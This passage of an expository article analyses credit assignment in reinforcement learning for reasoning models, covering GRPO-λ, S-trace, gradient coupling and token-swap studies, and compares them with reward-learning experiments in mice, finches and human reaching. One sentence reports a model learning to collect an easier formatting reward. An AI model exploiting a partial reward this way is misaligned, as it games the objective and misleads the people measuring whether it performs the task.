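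The GRPO-λ paper also tests a second weighting, "both", intended to make early tokens as important as late ones. In the trace at token $t$, token $j$ (counting from zero) gets the larger of $(\gamma\lambda)^{t-j}$ and $(\gamma\lambda)^{j}$. The first token therefore has a weight of 1 in every trace and never fades. Added up over an answer of 256 tokens, the weights are:

| Token | "Recent", 0.9 | "Recent", 0.98 | "Recent", 0.99 | "Both", 0.99 |
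|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 50 | 92 | 256 |
| 129th | 10 | 46 | 72 | 72 |
| Tenth from last | 6.5 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Both" nearly triples the weight of the first token and leaves the second half of the answer unchanged, so it does not restore a balance.

Another variant, called ε-weight, multiplies each token's loss by a number instead of accumulating traces. As printed, that number is $\sum_{l=0}^{t} (\gamma\lambda)^l$, which starts at 1 for the first token and rises towards 100 at $\gamma\lambda = 0.99$. This favours later tokens, the reverse of the "recent" column. Mou and colleagues restate the variant with the sum running from the token to the end of the answer, which would favour early tokens again, so it is unclear which version the experiments used. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that the trace and weight variants performed about equally well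 on average. If the printed formula is right, a preference for early tokens is unlikely to explain the gains, because favouring later tokens worked about as well.

### A weak justification for the replacement

To support the replacement, Parthasarathi and colleagues argue that the value at token $t$ can fall below the value at the start by at most the probability that the model would have ended its answer before token $t$. They conclude that GRPO's baseline is more accurate for early tokens.

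The four-step chain is a counterexample to the bound. Its value fell from 0.25 at the start to 0.20 after the second step. If the model never ends an answer that early, the bound is zero, which would rule out this fall. The proof holds for the average over all the answers the model might write, where gains and losses cancel, but credit assignment concerns how a particular chain departs from that average.

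A second gap is that the paper's appendix treats $\delta_t$ as the final outcome minus the current value. A TD error is only the change in value at one token, while the outcome minus the value already includes everything that happens afterwards, so adding it up along a trace counts those later events again. The researchers also tried using their bound as a correction to the advantage, and report that this made training worse or had no clear effect.

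### What GRPO-λ gained

The experiments used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four training sets of mathematics problems. Three had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, across the training sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4% | 34.6% |
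| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5% | 36.3% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-3B | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9% | 45.1% |

The headline gain of 4.5 points for the 7B model comes from one training set, on which accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.6%. The averages also include cases where traces did worse than ordinary GRPO. When the researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GRPO scored 40.5% and the eight trace variants scored between 29.7% and 40.1%.

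GRPO-λ also differs from the baseline in how much it penalizes wrong answers. Accumulated traces produce larger gradients, which can push the model far from its starting point, so Parthasarathi and colleagues raised every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1. In the earlier example with one correct answer out of four, the three wrong answers would each get −0.1 instead of −0.58, while the correct one would keep its +1.73. The paper lists this clamp among the settings specific to GRPO-λ, so some of the gain may come from the smaller penalties.

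The answers were also short, with a training limit of 256 tokens for the three smaller models and 768 for the largest, far fewer than hard competition problems can take. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence about credit assignment over long chains.

### S-trace and clipped updates

S-trace starts from a side effect of *clipping*, a safeguard that GRPO inherited from PPO. The training program often makes several updates from one batch of answers. For each token, it computes the ratio $r_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping stops the program from raising a token's probability in a correct answer once $r_t$ passes a limit such as 1.2, and from lowering it in a wrong answer once $r_t$ falls below a limit such as 0.8.

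GRPO-λ applies the clipping limit to the ratio of a whole trace, which is the product of many token ratios. If every token has become 1% more likely, a long trace at $\gamma\lambda = 0.98$ has a ratio of about $1.01^{50}$, or 1.64, and GRPO-λ discards its update. Mou and colleagues compared GRPO-λ with P-trace, a version of their own method that does not select tokens. On Qwen3-4B with $\lambda = 0.99$, they found that GRPO-λ clipped nearly 24 times as often as P-trace around step 200.

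Their remedy is to use the ratio of the later token that sends the credit, instead of the ratio of the whole trace. The weight of token $j$ is then

$$w_j = m_j r_j + \omega_j \sum_{t>j} (\gamma\lambda)^{t-j}\, m_t r_t,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$'s update survives clipping and 0 if it does not. The first term is the token's direct update, as in GRPO. The second is credit from later tokens, and $\omega_j$ decides whether the token receives it. The program sets $\omega_j$ to 1 for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each answer and to 0 for the rest.

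Suppose the probability of a selected token in a correct answer has risen from 0.30 to 0.39. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.3, so the limit on that ratio stops the token's direct update. If the tokens after it have barely changed, their updates still apply and continue to push its probability up. This uses more of the available signal, but it weakens the limit, which was meant to stop that token from moving further. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training unstable.

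They set $\gamma\lambda$ to 0.9, partly because their approximation gets worse as traces get longer. Their bound on the approximation error grows with $\gamma\lambda/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which is 9 when $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. The bound also grows with the KL divergence between the current model and the one that generated the answers.

At 0.9, with all ratios close to 1, an unselected token has a weight of 1 and a selected token has a weight of 10 unless it is near the end. The selected tokens, a fifth of the chain, get about 71% of the weight. For most of the chain, S-trace therefore amounts to multiplying the advantage by ten wherever the model's prediction was uncertain.

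### Extra credit for a fifth of the tokens

The 20% figure comes from an earlier experiment in which researchers trained only on high-entropy tokens. S-trace keeps the direct update for all tokens, so it would become ordinary GRPO if the selected share were zero. Mou and colleagues chose this design so that any gain would come from the traces and not from leaving tokens out.

S-trace therefore assigns credit to every step. A routine line of algebra gets the same credit as under GRPO, though its share of the total is smaller. The method cannot show what happens to steps that receive no credit.

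High-entropy tokens also may not mark the decisive steps. A model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities even though the choice doesn't affect the answer. The extra credit has the same sign as the answer's advantage, so when an answer is correct, training reinforces a bad decision at a high-entropy token ten times as strongly as a routine token.

### What S-trace gained

Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and measured *pass@16*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks, S-trace beat GRPO by 1.80 points on the 1.7B model and 6.17 points on the 4B model. It beat GRPO-λ by 2.32 points on the 1.7B model and 0.87 points on the 4B model. By subtraction, GRPO-λ alone was 0.52 points worse than GRPO on the 1.7B model but 5.30 points better on the 4B model, where selecting tokens added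 only the remaining 0.87 points.

These averages are sensitive to a few problems because two of the benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. Solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.67 points. An earlier version of the paper reported gains over GRPO of only 0.49 and 3.16 points, and GRPO-λ and S-trace were tied on the 4B model. It also reported a gain of about 3 points on an 8B model across six benchmarks.

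That version included a useful comparison on the 4B model:

| Tokens that receive credit from later ones | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 49.01% |
| All (P-trace) | 49.89% |
| A random 20% | 47.04% |
| The 20% with the highest entropy (S-trace) | 52.17% |

Giving extra credit to random tokens did worse than giving no extra credit, so the benefit depends on which tokens receive the credit. P-trace had such severe gradient spikes on the 1.7B model that the researchers left it out of the results.

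S-trace also produced shorter answers, averaging 1,353 tokens over training on the 4B model, compared with 1,518 for GRPO and 1,406 for GRPO-λ. Mou and colleagues suggest that noise builds up late in a chain and that strongly reinforced early tokens suppress it. This is doubtful because at $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, a token 44 places from the end already has 99% of the maximum trace weight, so early tokens have an advantage only over the last few dozen in an answer of more than a thousand. On the 8B model, GRPO-λ's answers eventually became longer than GRPO's.

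### Correct answers and unexamined steps

Neither paper measured the quality of intermediate steps, such as their validity or coherence. Both tracked accuracy, answer length and aspects of training such as clipping or KL divergence. Pass@16 is especially forgiving, because one lucky answer in sixteen counts as a success. The answers could have become shorter by losing repetition or by losing steps that a reader needs.

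The GRPO-λ experiments include one observation about a habit that had no reward of its own. In early runs that rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting, the model sometimes learned to collect the easier formatting reward. Parthasarathi and colleagues then taught the format beforehand with ordinary examples and rewarded only accuracy. The models kept using the format throughout reinforcement learning. However, those trained on the largest problem set, ORZMath-57K, were much worse at giving answers in a valid format on the benchmarks. Formatting is also a much simpler habit than coherent reasoning, and it may have been rewarded indirectly, since a checker has to find the answer before it can mark it correct.

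## Rewarding one part of a behaviour in mice and songbirds

Animal experiments show more directly what happens to the parts of a behaviour that earn nothing. Researchers choose one movement or one stretch of song, reward or punish only that, and record everything else the animal does. In mice, rewarding one movement at first made many others more frequent too, while in adult songbirds most of the song did not change.

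### One movement in a mouse's repertoire

Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, let mice wander around an open box while a wireless sensor recorded their movements. A program sorted these into about 34 types per mouse, and the researchers picked one type as the target. Whenever a mouse made that movement, light from an implanted fibre stimulated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds, releasing about as much dopamine as a sugar reward does. Fifteen mice carried the light-sensitive protein needed for this, and ten controls did not.

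After only 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice performed the target movement significantly more often. They also made more movements that resembled it, although these did not trigger the light, and fewer dissimilar ones. With further pairings, many of the similar movements declined again, until the target was the mice's most common action. Tang and colleagues checked whether the program had mistaken similar movements for the target, and found about one such error in 98,000 stimulations.

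The dissimilar movements may have declined partly because a mouse that spends more of a session on one movement has less time for others. That can't explain why the similar movements became more frequent. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements activate overlapping groups of neurons in the striatum, so dopamine that strengthens one movement also strengthens those similar to it. This would be a biological counterpart of gradient coupling.

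Timing also affected which movements became more frequent. Transitions between movements increased early in training if they usually occurred during the stimulation or up to 1.2 seconds before it, but not if they usually came afterwards. A synaptic trace lasting a second or so would produce this pattern. A movement could therefore be credited wrongly either because it resembled the target or because it happened to precede it. Similarity and timing together predicted changes in a movement's frequency better than either did alone.

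When the researchers rewarded a very different movement instead, the mice learned it in much the same way, and the old target fell back to its original frequency. The old target also became less frequent when the stimulation stopped altogether, but the mice kept producing unrewarded bursts of it, which may be why they relearned it quickly once the stimulation returned. A 2025 review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, describes a similar experiment in which the target stayed above its original frequency after the stimulation ended.

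### Two movements in order

Tang and colleagues then rewarded the mouse only when it made movement T1 and later movement T2, with any delay and any other movements in between. Fourteen of 15 mice eventually performed the sequence often enough to meet the researchers' criterion. Mice whose two movements naturally occurred close together learned faster.

In the slow learners, credit reached T2 first. The mice began to favour T2 over similar movements before T1 had become any more precise. Meanwhile, the delay between the two movements shrank. Once the typical delay fell below two to four seconds, the mice often began to perform the sequence much more frequently, and T1 then became more precise too. In the fast learners, the two movements improved more or less together.

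The mice thus solved a long credit assignment problem partly by shortening it. A reasoning model is less able to do this. If a substitution must be followed by 8,000 tokens of algebra to reach the answer, the model can shorten that gap only by finding a shorter solution.

Tang and colleagues caution that a mouse has a limited range of behaviour in an open box, and that different patterns of dopamine release could change how far back the credit reaches. T1 was also not a fully unscored step, because the mouse got no reward without it.

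### One segment of a finished song

An adult zebra finch sings nearly the same sequence of sounds every time. In *Flexibility in motor timing constrains the topology and dynamics of pattern generator circuits*, Pehlevan, Ali and Ölveczky (2018) tested whether a finch could change the length of one segment of its song without disturbing the others. A computer measured the target segment as the bird sang and played a loud burst of noise if the segment was too short. After three to five days, the researchers switched to playing the noise when the segment was too long.

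Across 18 birds, the target segments changed by an average of 2.9 milliseconds a day beyond their normal drift. The other 120 segments did not change significantly, wherever they were in the song. The researchers ignored the direction of each change when averaging, so lengthening in one segment could not cancel out shortening in another.

Six of the birds also had to change two segments at once, in opposite directions. The two changes didn't interfere with each other, as each segment changed by about 3.0 milliseconds a day, compared with 2.8 when the birds had only one to change.

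### When one part can change alone

Pehlevan and colleagues worked out what a network needs for this to be possible. Let $I_\alpha$ be the length of segment $\alpha$, which depends on the strengths $W_i$ of the connections between neurons. The reward $R$ depends only on $I_\alpha$. A learner that follows the gradient of the reward changes each connection by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial W_i} = \eta\,\frac{dR}{dI_\alpha}\,\frac{\partial I_\alpha}{\partial W_i},$$

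where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Another segment $\beta$ depends on the same connections, so for small changes its length shifts by

$$\Delta I_\beta = \sum_i \frac{\partial I_\beta}{\partial W_i}\,\Delta W_i = \eta\,\frac{dR}{dI_\alpha}\sum_i \frac{\partial I_\alpha}{\partial W_i}\,\frac{\partial I_\beta}{\partial W_i}.$$

The last sum is the inner product of the two segments' gradients. While the reward is still changing $\alpha$, segment $\beta$ stays the same only if this sum is zero, meaning the gradients are orthogonal. The *interference matrix* $M$ contains the inner products for every pair of segments. When training changes $\alpha$ by one millisecond, $\beta$ changes by $M_{\beta\alpha}/M_{\alpha\alpha}$ milliseconds.

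Take a network with just two connections. Strengthening the first by one unit lengthens $\alpha$ by 3 ms and $\beta$ by 1 ms, while strengthening the second lengthens $\alpha$ by 1 ms and $\beta$ by 2 ms. The gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the interference matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a reward for lengthening $\alpha$ strengthens the connections by 0.3 and 0.1. Segment $\alpha$ grows by 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.0 ms. Segment $\beta$ also grows, by 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 ms, although the reward was only for lengthening $\alpha$.

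Adding an equally strong reward for shortening $\beta$ changes the connections by −0.1 and −0.2, which shortens both segments by 0.5 ms. With both rewards, $\alpha$ changes at half speed and $\beta$ does not change. The finches learned two opposite changes at full speed, so their song circuit must be much closer to orthogonal than the one in this example.

Orthogonality does not require each segment to have its own connections. If the gradient of $\beta$ were (−1, 3), both connections would still affect both segments, but the reward for $\alpha$ would change $\beta$ by −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. This balance is easily lost, because the gradients can change as the connections do, and they have to stay orthogonal throughout learning. An animal learning by trial and error also has only a noisy estimate of the gradient, so it might strengthen the first connection by 0.4 instead of 0.3, which would shrink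 $\beta$ by 0.1 ms.

### Chains and recurrent networks

In a *feedforward chain*, groups of neurons fire one after another, and each group triggers the next. Strengthening the connections into one group makes it fire sooner. All later groups then fire sooner by the same amount, so the intervals between them keep their length. Each interval depends on its own connections, so the gradients for different intervals are orthogonal.

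This works only while the strength of each connection stays within limits. If a connection becomes strong enough to make a neuron fire twice, the extra signal can also speed up later groups. If it becomes too weak, the activity dies out before it reaches the end of the chain.

In a *recurrent network*, neurons feed back on one another, and the same connections help shape many moments. Pehlevan and colleagues trained such networks, each with 500 neurons, to mark out ten intervals of 50 milliseconds. They also built a feedforward chain of 1,350 neurons with intervals of about the same length. For each network, they calculated the average change in the other intervals as a share of the change in the target interval, then measured this share in simulations of trial-and-error learning.

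| Network | Interference calculated from gradients | Interference in simulated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with its output fed back in | About 20% to almost 100% | About 35% or more |
| Recurrent, trained to return to a fixed course | About 12% | About 20% |
| Feedforward chain | 0% | About 1% |

The highest figures came from networks with strong feedback. The feedback returned them to almost the same state at the start of nearly every interval, so changing one connection had nearly the same effect on each interval. Strong feedback also made the networks better at withstanding disturbances, so the more robust networks were less flexible.

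The networks trained to return to a fixed course had a different problem. When one interval grew longer, its neighbours tended to become shorter to compensate.

Only the chain matched the finches, whose untargeted segments changed by about 0.7% of their original length. The comparison is loose because the percentages in the table are shares of the target's change. In both the chain and the birds' song, segments became less variable when training shortened them and more variable when it lengthened them. The recurrent networks showed no consistent pattern.

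The researchers also tried to protect the other intervals in the recurrent networks by rewarding each one for staying at its original length. This did not reliably reduce the interference, because the extra rewards interfered with one another and with training the target interval. Rewarding every part of a sequence therefore does not guarantee that each part will stay as intended, at least in small networks with noisy learning. Language models are closer to the recurrent networks, since they use the same parameters for every token.

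### Changing the order of syllables

Making a segment slightly longer is a small adjustment. Bengalese finches sing their syllables in a variable order, so experiments with them can test something more like choosing the next step in a chain.

*Songbirds can learn flexible contextual control over syllable sequencing* (Veit, Tian et al., 2021) describes a bird that sang the syllables "ab" followed by either "c" or "d". The researchers played a burst of noise when it sang "d" under yellow light or "c" under green light. After an average of 33 days of such training, the eight birds' choices differed by 27 percentage points between the two colours, compared with 1 point beforehand. The birds also shifted their choices appropriately with the light colour in test periods without noise.

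A bird could have avoided the noise by singing "ab" less often, which would have changed earlier parts of its song, but most did not. In the typical bird, the choice immediately before the target accounted for 85% of the difference between the songs under the two lights. The share was below half in one bird, which was also the worst learner.

This measure compares songs under one light with songs under the other, so it would miss any drift that affected both equally. Veit and colleagues also left out three birds that didn't complete the training, one of them because its syllable order lost its variability early on, which would be called a loss of entropy in a language model.

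Kawaji, Fujibayashi and Abe (2024), in *Goal-directed and flexible modulation of syllable sequence within birdsong*, used a reward closer to an outcome reward. They waited until a finch had finished its song, then showed it a silent video of another finch if it had repeated a chosen syllable often enough. In one bird, the probability of another repetition after two in a row rose by about 8 percentage points. The probabilities of other common transitions changed by about 0.33 points on average.

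Kawaji and colleagues also compared how often three birds sang their most common three-syllable sequences before and after training. The correlation between the two sets of frequencies was 0.79, not significantly different from the 0.72 for birds without training. With so few birds, the comparison could easily miss a moderate disturbance.

Birds earned the video for a run of repetitions anywhere in the song, but each bird lengthened its runs mainly at one place. A single late reward thus produced a local change, although the reward did not indicate where in the song to make it. It probably helped that the rest of the song varied little, so the rewarded change stood out.

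Some parts of the song were harder to change than others. One bird learned to favour either "f-bca" or "da-bca", which occur in similar contexts, but failed to learn to favour either "baca" or "dabe", which occur in different contexts.

### Drift where no error is corrected

Human reaching shows a less stable pattern. In *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions*, van Beers, Brenner and Smeets (2013) asked six people to reach 200 times for a 6-centimetre line without seeing their hand. After each attempt, they saw where they had landed. Their score depended only on their distance from the line, so their position along it didn't matter.

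The researchers measured how strongly each landing point correlated with the next. When the line pointed in the direction of the reach, the average correlation was 0.03 for the distance from the line and 0.54 for the position along it. People corrected errors in their distance from the line but drifted along it, with each reach ending near the one before.

A simple model describes both directions:

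$$m_t = m_{t-1} - B\,e_{t-1} + r_t.$$

Here $m_t$ is the point the person aims for, $e_{t-1}$ is the previous error, $B$ is the strength of the correction and $r_t$ is random noise in planning. Noise is added in both directions, but $B$ is close to zero along the line, so the noise there accumulates almost uncorrected. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the aim is typically about 10 mm from its starting point after 100 uncorrected reaches. With $B = 0.3$ and no other noise, the typical distance stays at about 1.4 mm.

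The people in the experiment drifted less than this model predicts. If they had made no corrections along the line, the correlation in that direction should have been about 0.80. Some people drifted towards an end of the line and then began to correct themselves to avoid missing it. When the target was an arc, many aimed for its middle even though they didn't need to, and they drifted much less, so even a mild preference can apparently limit drift.

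Reward alone might also cause this wandering. In *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, Lao and colleagues (2019) simulated the same task with a model learner that received only hit-or-miss feedback. After each hit, the learner moves its aim 40% of the way towards where the hand landed. After a miss, it keeps its aim and makes the next reach more variable. A reach that lands far along the line is still a hit, so the aim shifts towards it, and the position along the line begins to wander.

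The two explanations have different consequences for language models. Van Beers and colleagues attribute the drift to noise that builds up by itself, but a language model's parameters change only through training. In the simulation by Cashaback and colleagues, the drift comes from reinforcing every detail of a success, relevant or not. GRPO does the same when it reinforces a harmless sign slip in a correct answer. Setting the advantage to zero on irrelevant tokens would remove this source of drift, so sparse credit could make the unscored steps more stable, though gradient coupling would remain.

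Less variation in irrelevant details could also make learning easier. *Failure induces task-irrelevant exploration during a stencil task* (2023) gives the example of a person who changes both the direction and length of a reach and then succeeds. The person cannot tell which change to keep.

### Why the song stays stable

The researchers did not score the finches' other segments, but the birds could still monitor them by ear. According to *Neural circuit-wide analysis of changes to gene expression during deafening-induced birdsong destabilization* (2023), finches use their hearing to maintain their song, and after they are deafened, both the syllables and their order gradually deteriorate. In *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* (2024), ten birds that had learned to shift the pitch of a syllable did not return to their original pitch after the researchers deafened them.

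An adult finch can therefore compare each performance with a standard for the whole song. The mice had no comparable reason to keep each movement at its old frequency. This may explain why the effects of reward spread more widely in the mice, but the experiments also differed in species, type of feedback and what the researchers measured. No experiment trained the same animals both before and after a behaviour had become stable.

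Finches also keep feedback about song separate from feedback about other behaviour. Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018), in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, played bursts of noise when a finch sang a syllable at too low a pitch, and the birds raised the pitch by 8.8 Hz a day. But birds came to prefer a perch that triggered the same noise when they landed on it. They avoided a perch that triggered a flashing light, but the light did not change their song. In GRPO, by contrast, a single reward can affect all the parameters being trained.

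Like the adult finch, a pretrained language model starts reinforcement learning with well-established habits. The closest equivalent to the bird's comparison with its own song is the KL penalty, which some developers still use.

The biggest difference is that the segments of a song do not follow logically from one another. If a finch lengthens one segment by 3 milliseconds, ideally the others stay exactly as they were. In a reasoning chain, changing one step often requires changing the next. If training corrects x = −5 to x = 5 in the third step and the fourth step still uses −5, the chain becomes incoherent. The model has to keep deriving each step from the ones before it, and neither the length of a song segment nor the frequency of a mouse's movement measures anything like that.

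## How one outcome reward changes only a few tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but the update changes some tokens' probabilities more than others. Each token's probability also depends on the updates for all the other tokens in the batch, an effect called gradient coupling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, compared the probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO step. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, becoming less likely in a correct answer or more likely in a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues call this *token flipping*. The shares of rising and falling tokens were about the same in correct and wrong answers. Token flipping mostly disappeared when they updated the model on correct answers alone, which suggests that it comes from an interaction between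 correct and wrong answers.

### How an update to one token changes another

Write $g_j$ for the gradient that makes token $j$ more likely, $A_k$ for the advantage of the answer containing token $k$, $N$ for the number of tokens in the batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate. For a small update,

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big).$$

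The first term is the token's own update. The sum is gradient coupling, and its inner products have the same form as the entries of the songbird interference matrix.

Comparing full gradients takes a lot of computation, so Cheng and colleagues approximated them with the gradients of the model's output layer. The inner product then splits into two factors, one measuring how similar the model's internal states are at the two positions and the other comparing its prediction errors there. For two copies of the same token with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, the second factor is approximately $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. This is 0.49 when both probabilities are 0.3, but 0.0001 when both are 0.99. For two different tokens, the factor is usually close to zero. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between copies of the same token when the model gave both probabilities well below 1.

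The formula also implies an exception. Suppose two answers reach the same point, where the model gives each of two tokens a probability of one half, and each answer takes a different token. The factor between the tokens is −0.5, as large as either token's own term but with the opposite sign. If one answer is right and the other wrong, penalizing the wrong answer's token directly raises the probability of the right answer's token, so coupling strengthens the credit at this kind of fork.

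### What cancels and what remains

Of the four earlier answers to "If 3x + 1 = 16, what is the absolute value of x?", the correct one had an advantage of +1.73 and the three wrong ones had −0.58 each. We treat each phrase below as a single uncertain token, and assume that its own term has size 1 and that two copies have an inner product of 0.8.

All four answers begin with "Let's solve for x". In the correct answer, the phrase gets +1.73 from that answer's update and 0.8 × (−1.73) from the three wrong answers together, for a net of +0.35. The phrase "let me check" appears only in the correct answer and keeps the full +1.73.

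The second answer contained correct algebra but reported the wrong result. If the correct answer contains the same line of algebra and the other two do not, the line in the second answer gets −0.58 + 0.8 × 1.73 = +0.81, so it becomes more likely even though it appears in a wrong answer.

| Phrase | Answers containing it | Change in the correct answer | Change in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
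| "Let's solve for x" | All four | +0.35 | −0.12 |
| "subtract 1 from both sides" | The correct one and one wrong one | +1.27 | +0.81 |
| "let me check" | Only the correct one | +1.73 | – |

According to the *cancellation hypothesis*, opposing signals cancel for tokens that right and wrong answers share, while tokens more specific to right answers keep most of their credit. The remaining signal for a given feature is proportional to the covariance between an answer's advantage and how much of that feature the answer contains. A reward for the whole answer thus produces token-level credit without a value network.

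However, a phrase can covary with the reward without causing it. "Let me check" gets +1.73 even if the check found nothing, and we can only learn from further samples that it made no difference.

### Tests of the hypothesis

To test whether the coupling formula identifies the right tokens, Cheng and colleagues ran the same update with and without a selected set of tokens and compared the effect on another token. Their *boost rate* is the share of cases in which including the selected tokens raised the other token's probability. It was 50% for randomly chosen tokens and 75% for tokens that were both identical to the other token and low in confidence. For tokens that met only one condition, it was 66% for one condition and 43% for the other.

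These tests used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimizer for training language models. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each parameter's gradient, which would have hidden differences in how much each token contributed. The output-layer approximation is also rough. It correctly predicted the direction of a token's change about 70% of the time. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the coupling pattern than for exact predictions about individual tokens.

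Another comparison applied different updates to the same saved model, using the same batch of answers. An update on the correct answers alone mostly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, which are common in all answers. Ordinary GRPO shifted the increase towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect reasoning steps, as the hypothesis predicts.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the tokens whose probability GRPO raised were useful. For each sampled token, they generated 256 continuations with the token in place and 256 from just before it, then compared the success rates to estimate the token's value. The raised tokens had higher values than the lowered ones in both correct and wrong answers. The difference was on the order of thousandths, and it shrank or reversed when nearly all the answers in a group were right or nearly all were wrong.

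Cancellation therefore falls far short of solving credit assignment. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the shared advantage into a token's own contribution and the sum of all other tokens' contributions, and treats that sum as noise. In the earlier four-step chain, this noise added 0.85 to the credit of the harmful second step. Cancellation can remove the noise if wrong answers contain the same step, but all of it remains if the step appears only in this one correct answer.

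The hypothesis has a practical consequence for how training batches are split. Software often splits them at random into smaller updates, so a question's right and wrong answers may end up in different updates and fail to cancel. Cheng and colleagues kept each question's answers together and balanced the number of right and wrong answers in each update. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary training run had collapsed, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for the more stable Qwen3-4B.

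### Where a trained model differs from its base

Thousands of such updates leave most token probabilities almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took answers written by RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence.

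On AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO and no KL penalty. It was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO model.

Their main measure kept only the most likely tokens, up to 70% of the total probability, so it can miss some changes. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.75 to 0.95 would count as unchanged because it is the only one kept in both models. But the pattern also held when they used the full distributions.

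Changed positions were most common near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. At these positions, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top tokens had a base probability below 0.01.

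### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether these few differences mattered, Meng and colleagues generated answers with one model but took the token from the other wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set threshold. They did this with each model in each role, with 32 answers per problem.

| Model writing the answer | Test | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
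|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with SimpleRL tokens | AIME 2024 | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| Base, with DAPO tokens | AIME 2024 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| SimpleRL, with base tokens | AIME 2024 | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO, with base tokens | AIME 2024 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| Base, with SimpleRL tokens | AIME 2025 | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| SimpleRL, with base tokens | AIME 2025 | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |

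The counts leave out cases where the second model chose the same token as the first. In the first row, the trained model took over about 75 times per answer and chose a different token 38 of those times.

The base model could therefore write over 96% of an answer and still match SimpleRL, as long as the trained model wrote the rest. This is good evidence that the base model could already do most of the intermediate work. But the experiment also relied on the trained model to decide where to intervene, since both models had to make a prediction at every position, so it does not show how to find those positions before training.

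*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a more selective rule, which replaced a base model's token when training had made that token much less likely. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to match the trained models. Choosing positions by KL divergence or entropy required more replacements, and choosing them at random raised accuracy much more slowly.

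### Why plausible substitutes can derail a chain

The base model's substitutes were mostly reasonable words, and some looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but accuracy still collapsed. Meng and colleagues explain that two tokens with the same local meaning can lead to different probabilities for everything that follows.

The damage from each swap may also have been small. If each of the 29 swaps in the SimpleRL model's answers removed 4% of the remaining chance of success, accuracy would fall from 25.5% to $25.5 \times 0.96^{29}$, or about 7.8%. For the DAPO model, a loss of about 1% per swap would be enough. Accuracy did change gradually as the number of swaps increased, in both directions. The tokens that matter are a small share of the text, but each one need not change the chance of success by much, and a reader could easily miss a loss of 1% or 4%.

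A failed answer can also be coherent. If the swapped-in token leads the model to argue case by case instead of making a useful substitution, each later step may follow from the previous ones until the model reaches its length limit or makes an error. The swap experiments measured only accuracy, so they cannot distinguish this kind of failure from a breakdown in the reasoning.

### Why confident predictions barely move

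Part of the explanation lies in the size of the gradients. The model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* shows that the total size of a token's gradient with respect to these scores is

$$2\,|w|\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $w$ is its advantage multiplied by the ratio of its new to old probability. With the same $w$, a token at 0.30 has a gradient 70 times as large as one at 0.99. In a DAPO step that the researchers examined, low-probability tokens were rare but accounted for most of the total gradient.

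The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while preventing it from sampling the least likely tokens. Excluding even the bottom 5% of probability at each position substantially reduced performance, and stronger filters reduced it further, so some rare tokens are evidently useful discoveries.

Gradient size explains why training barely changes confident predictions. It doesn't explain why Meng and colleagues also found very little change at a noticeable number of high-entropy positions. The gradients at these positions may cancel. For example, if "so" and "therefore" are equally common in right and wrong answers, their large gradients largely offset one another.

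### Why training stays near the starting model

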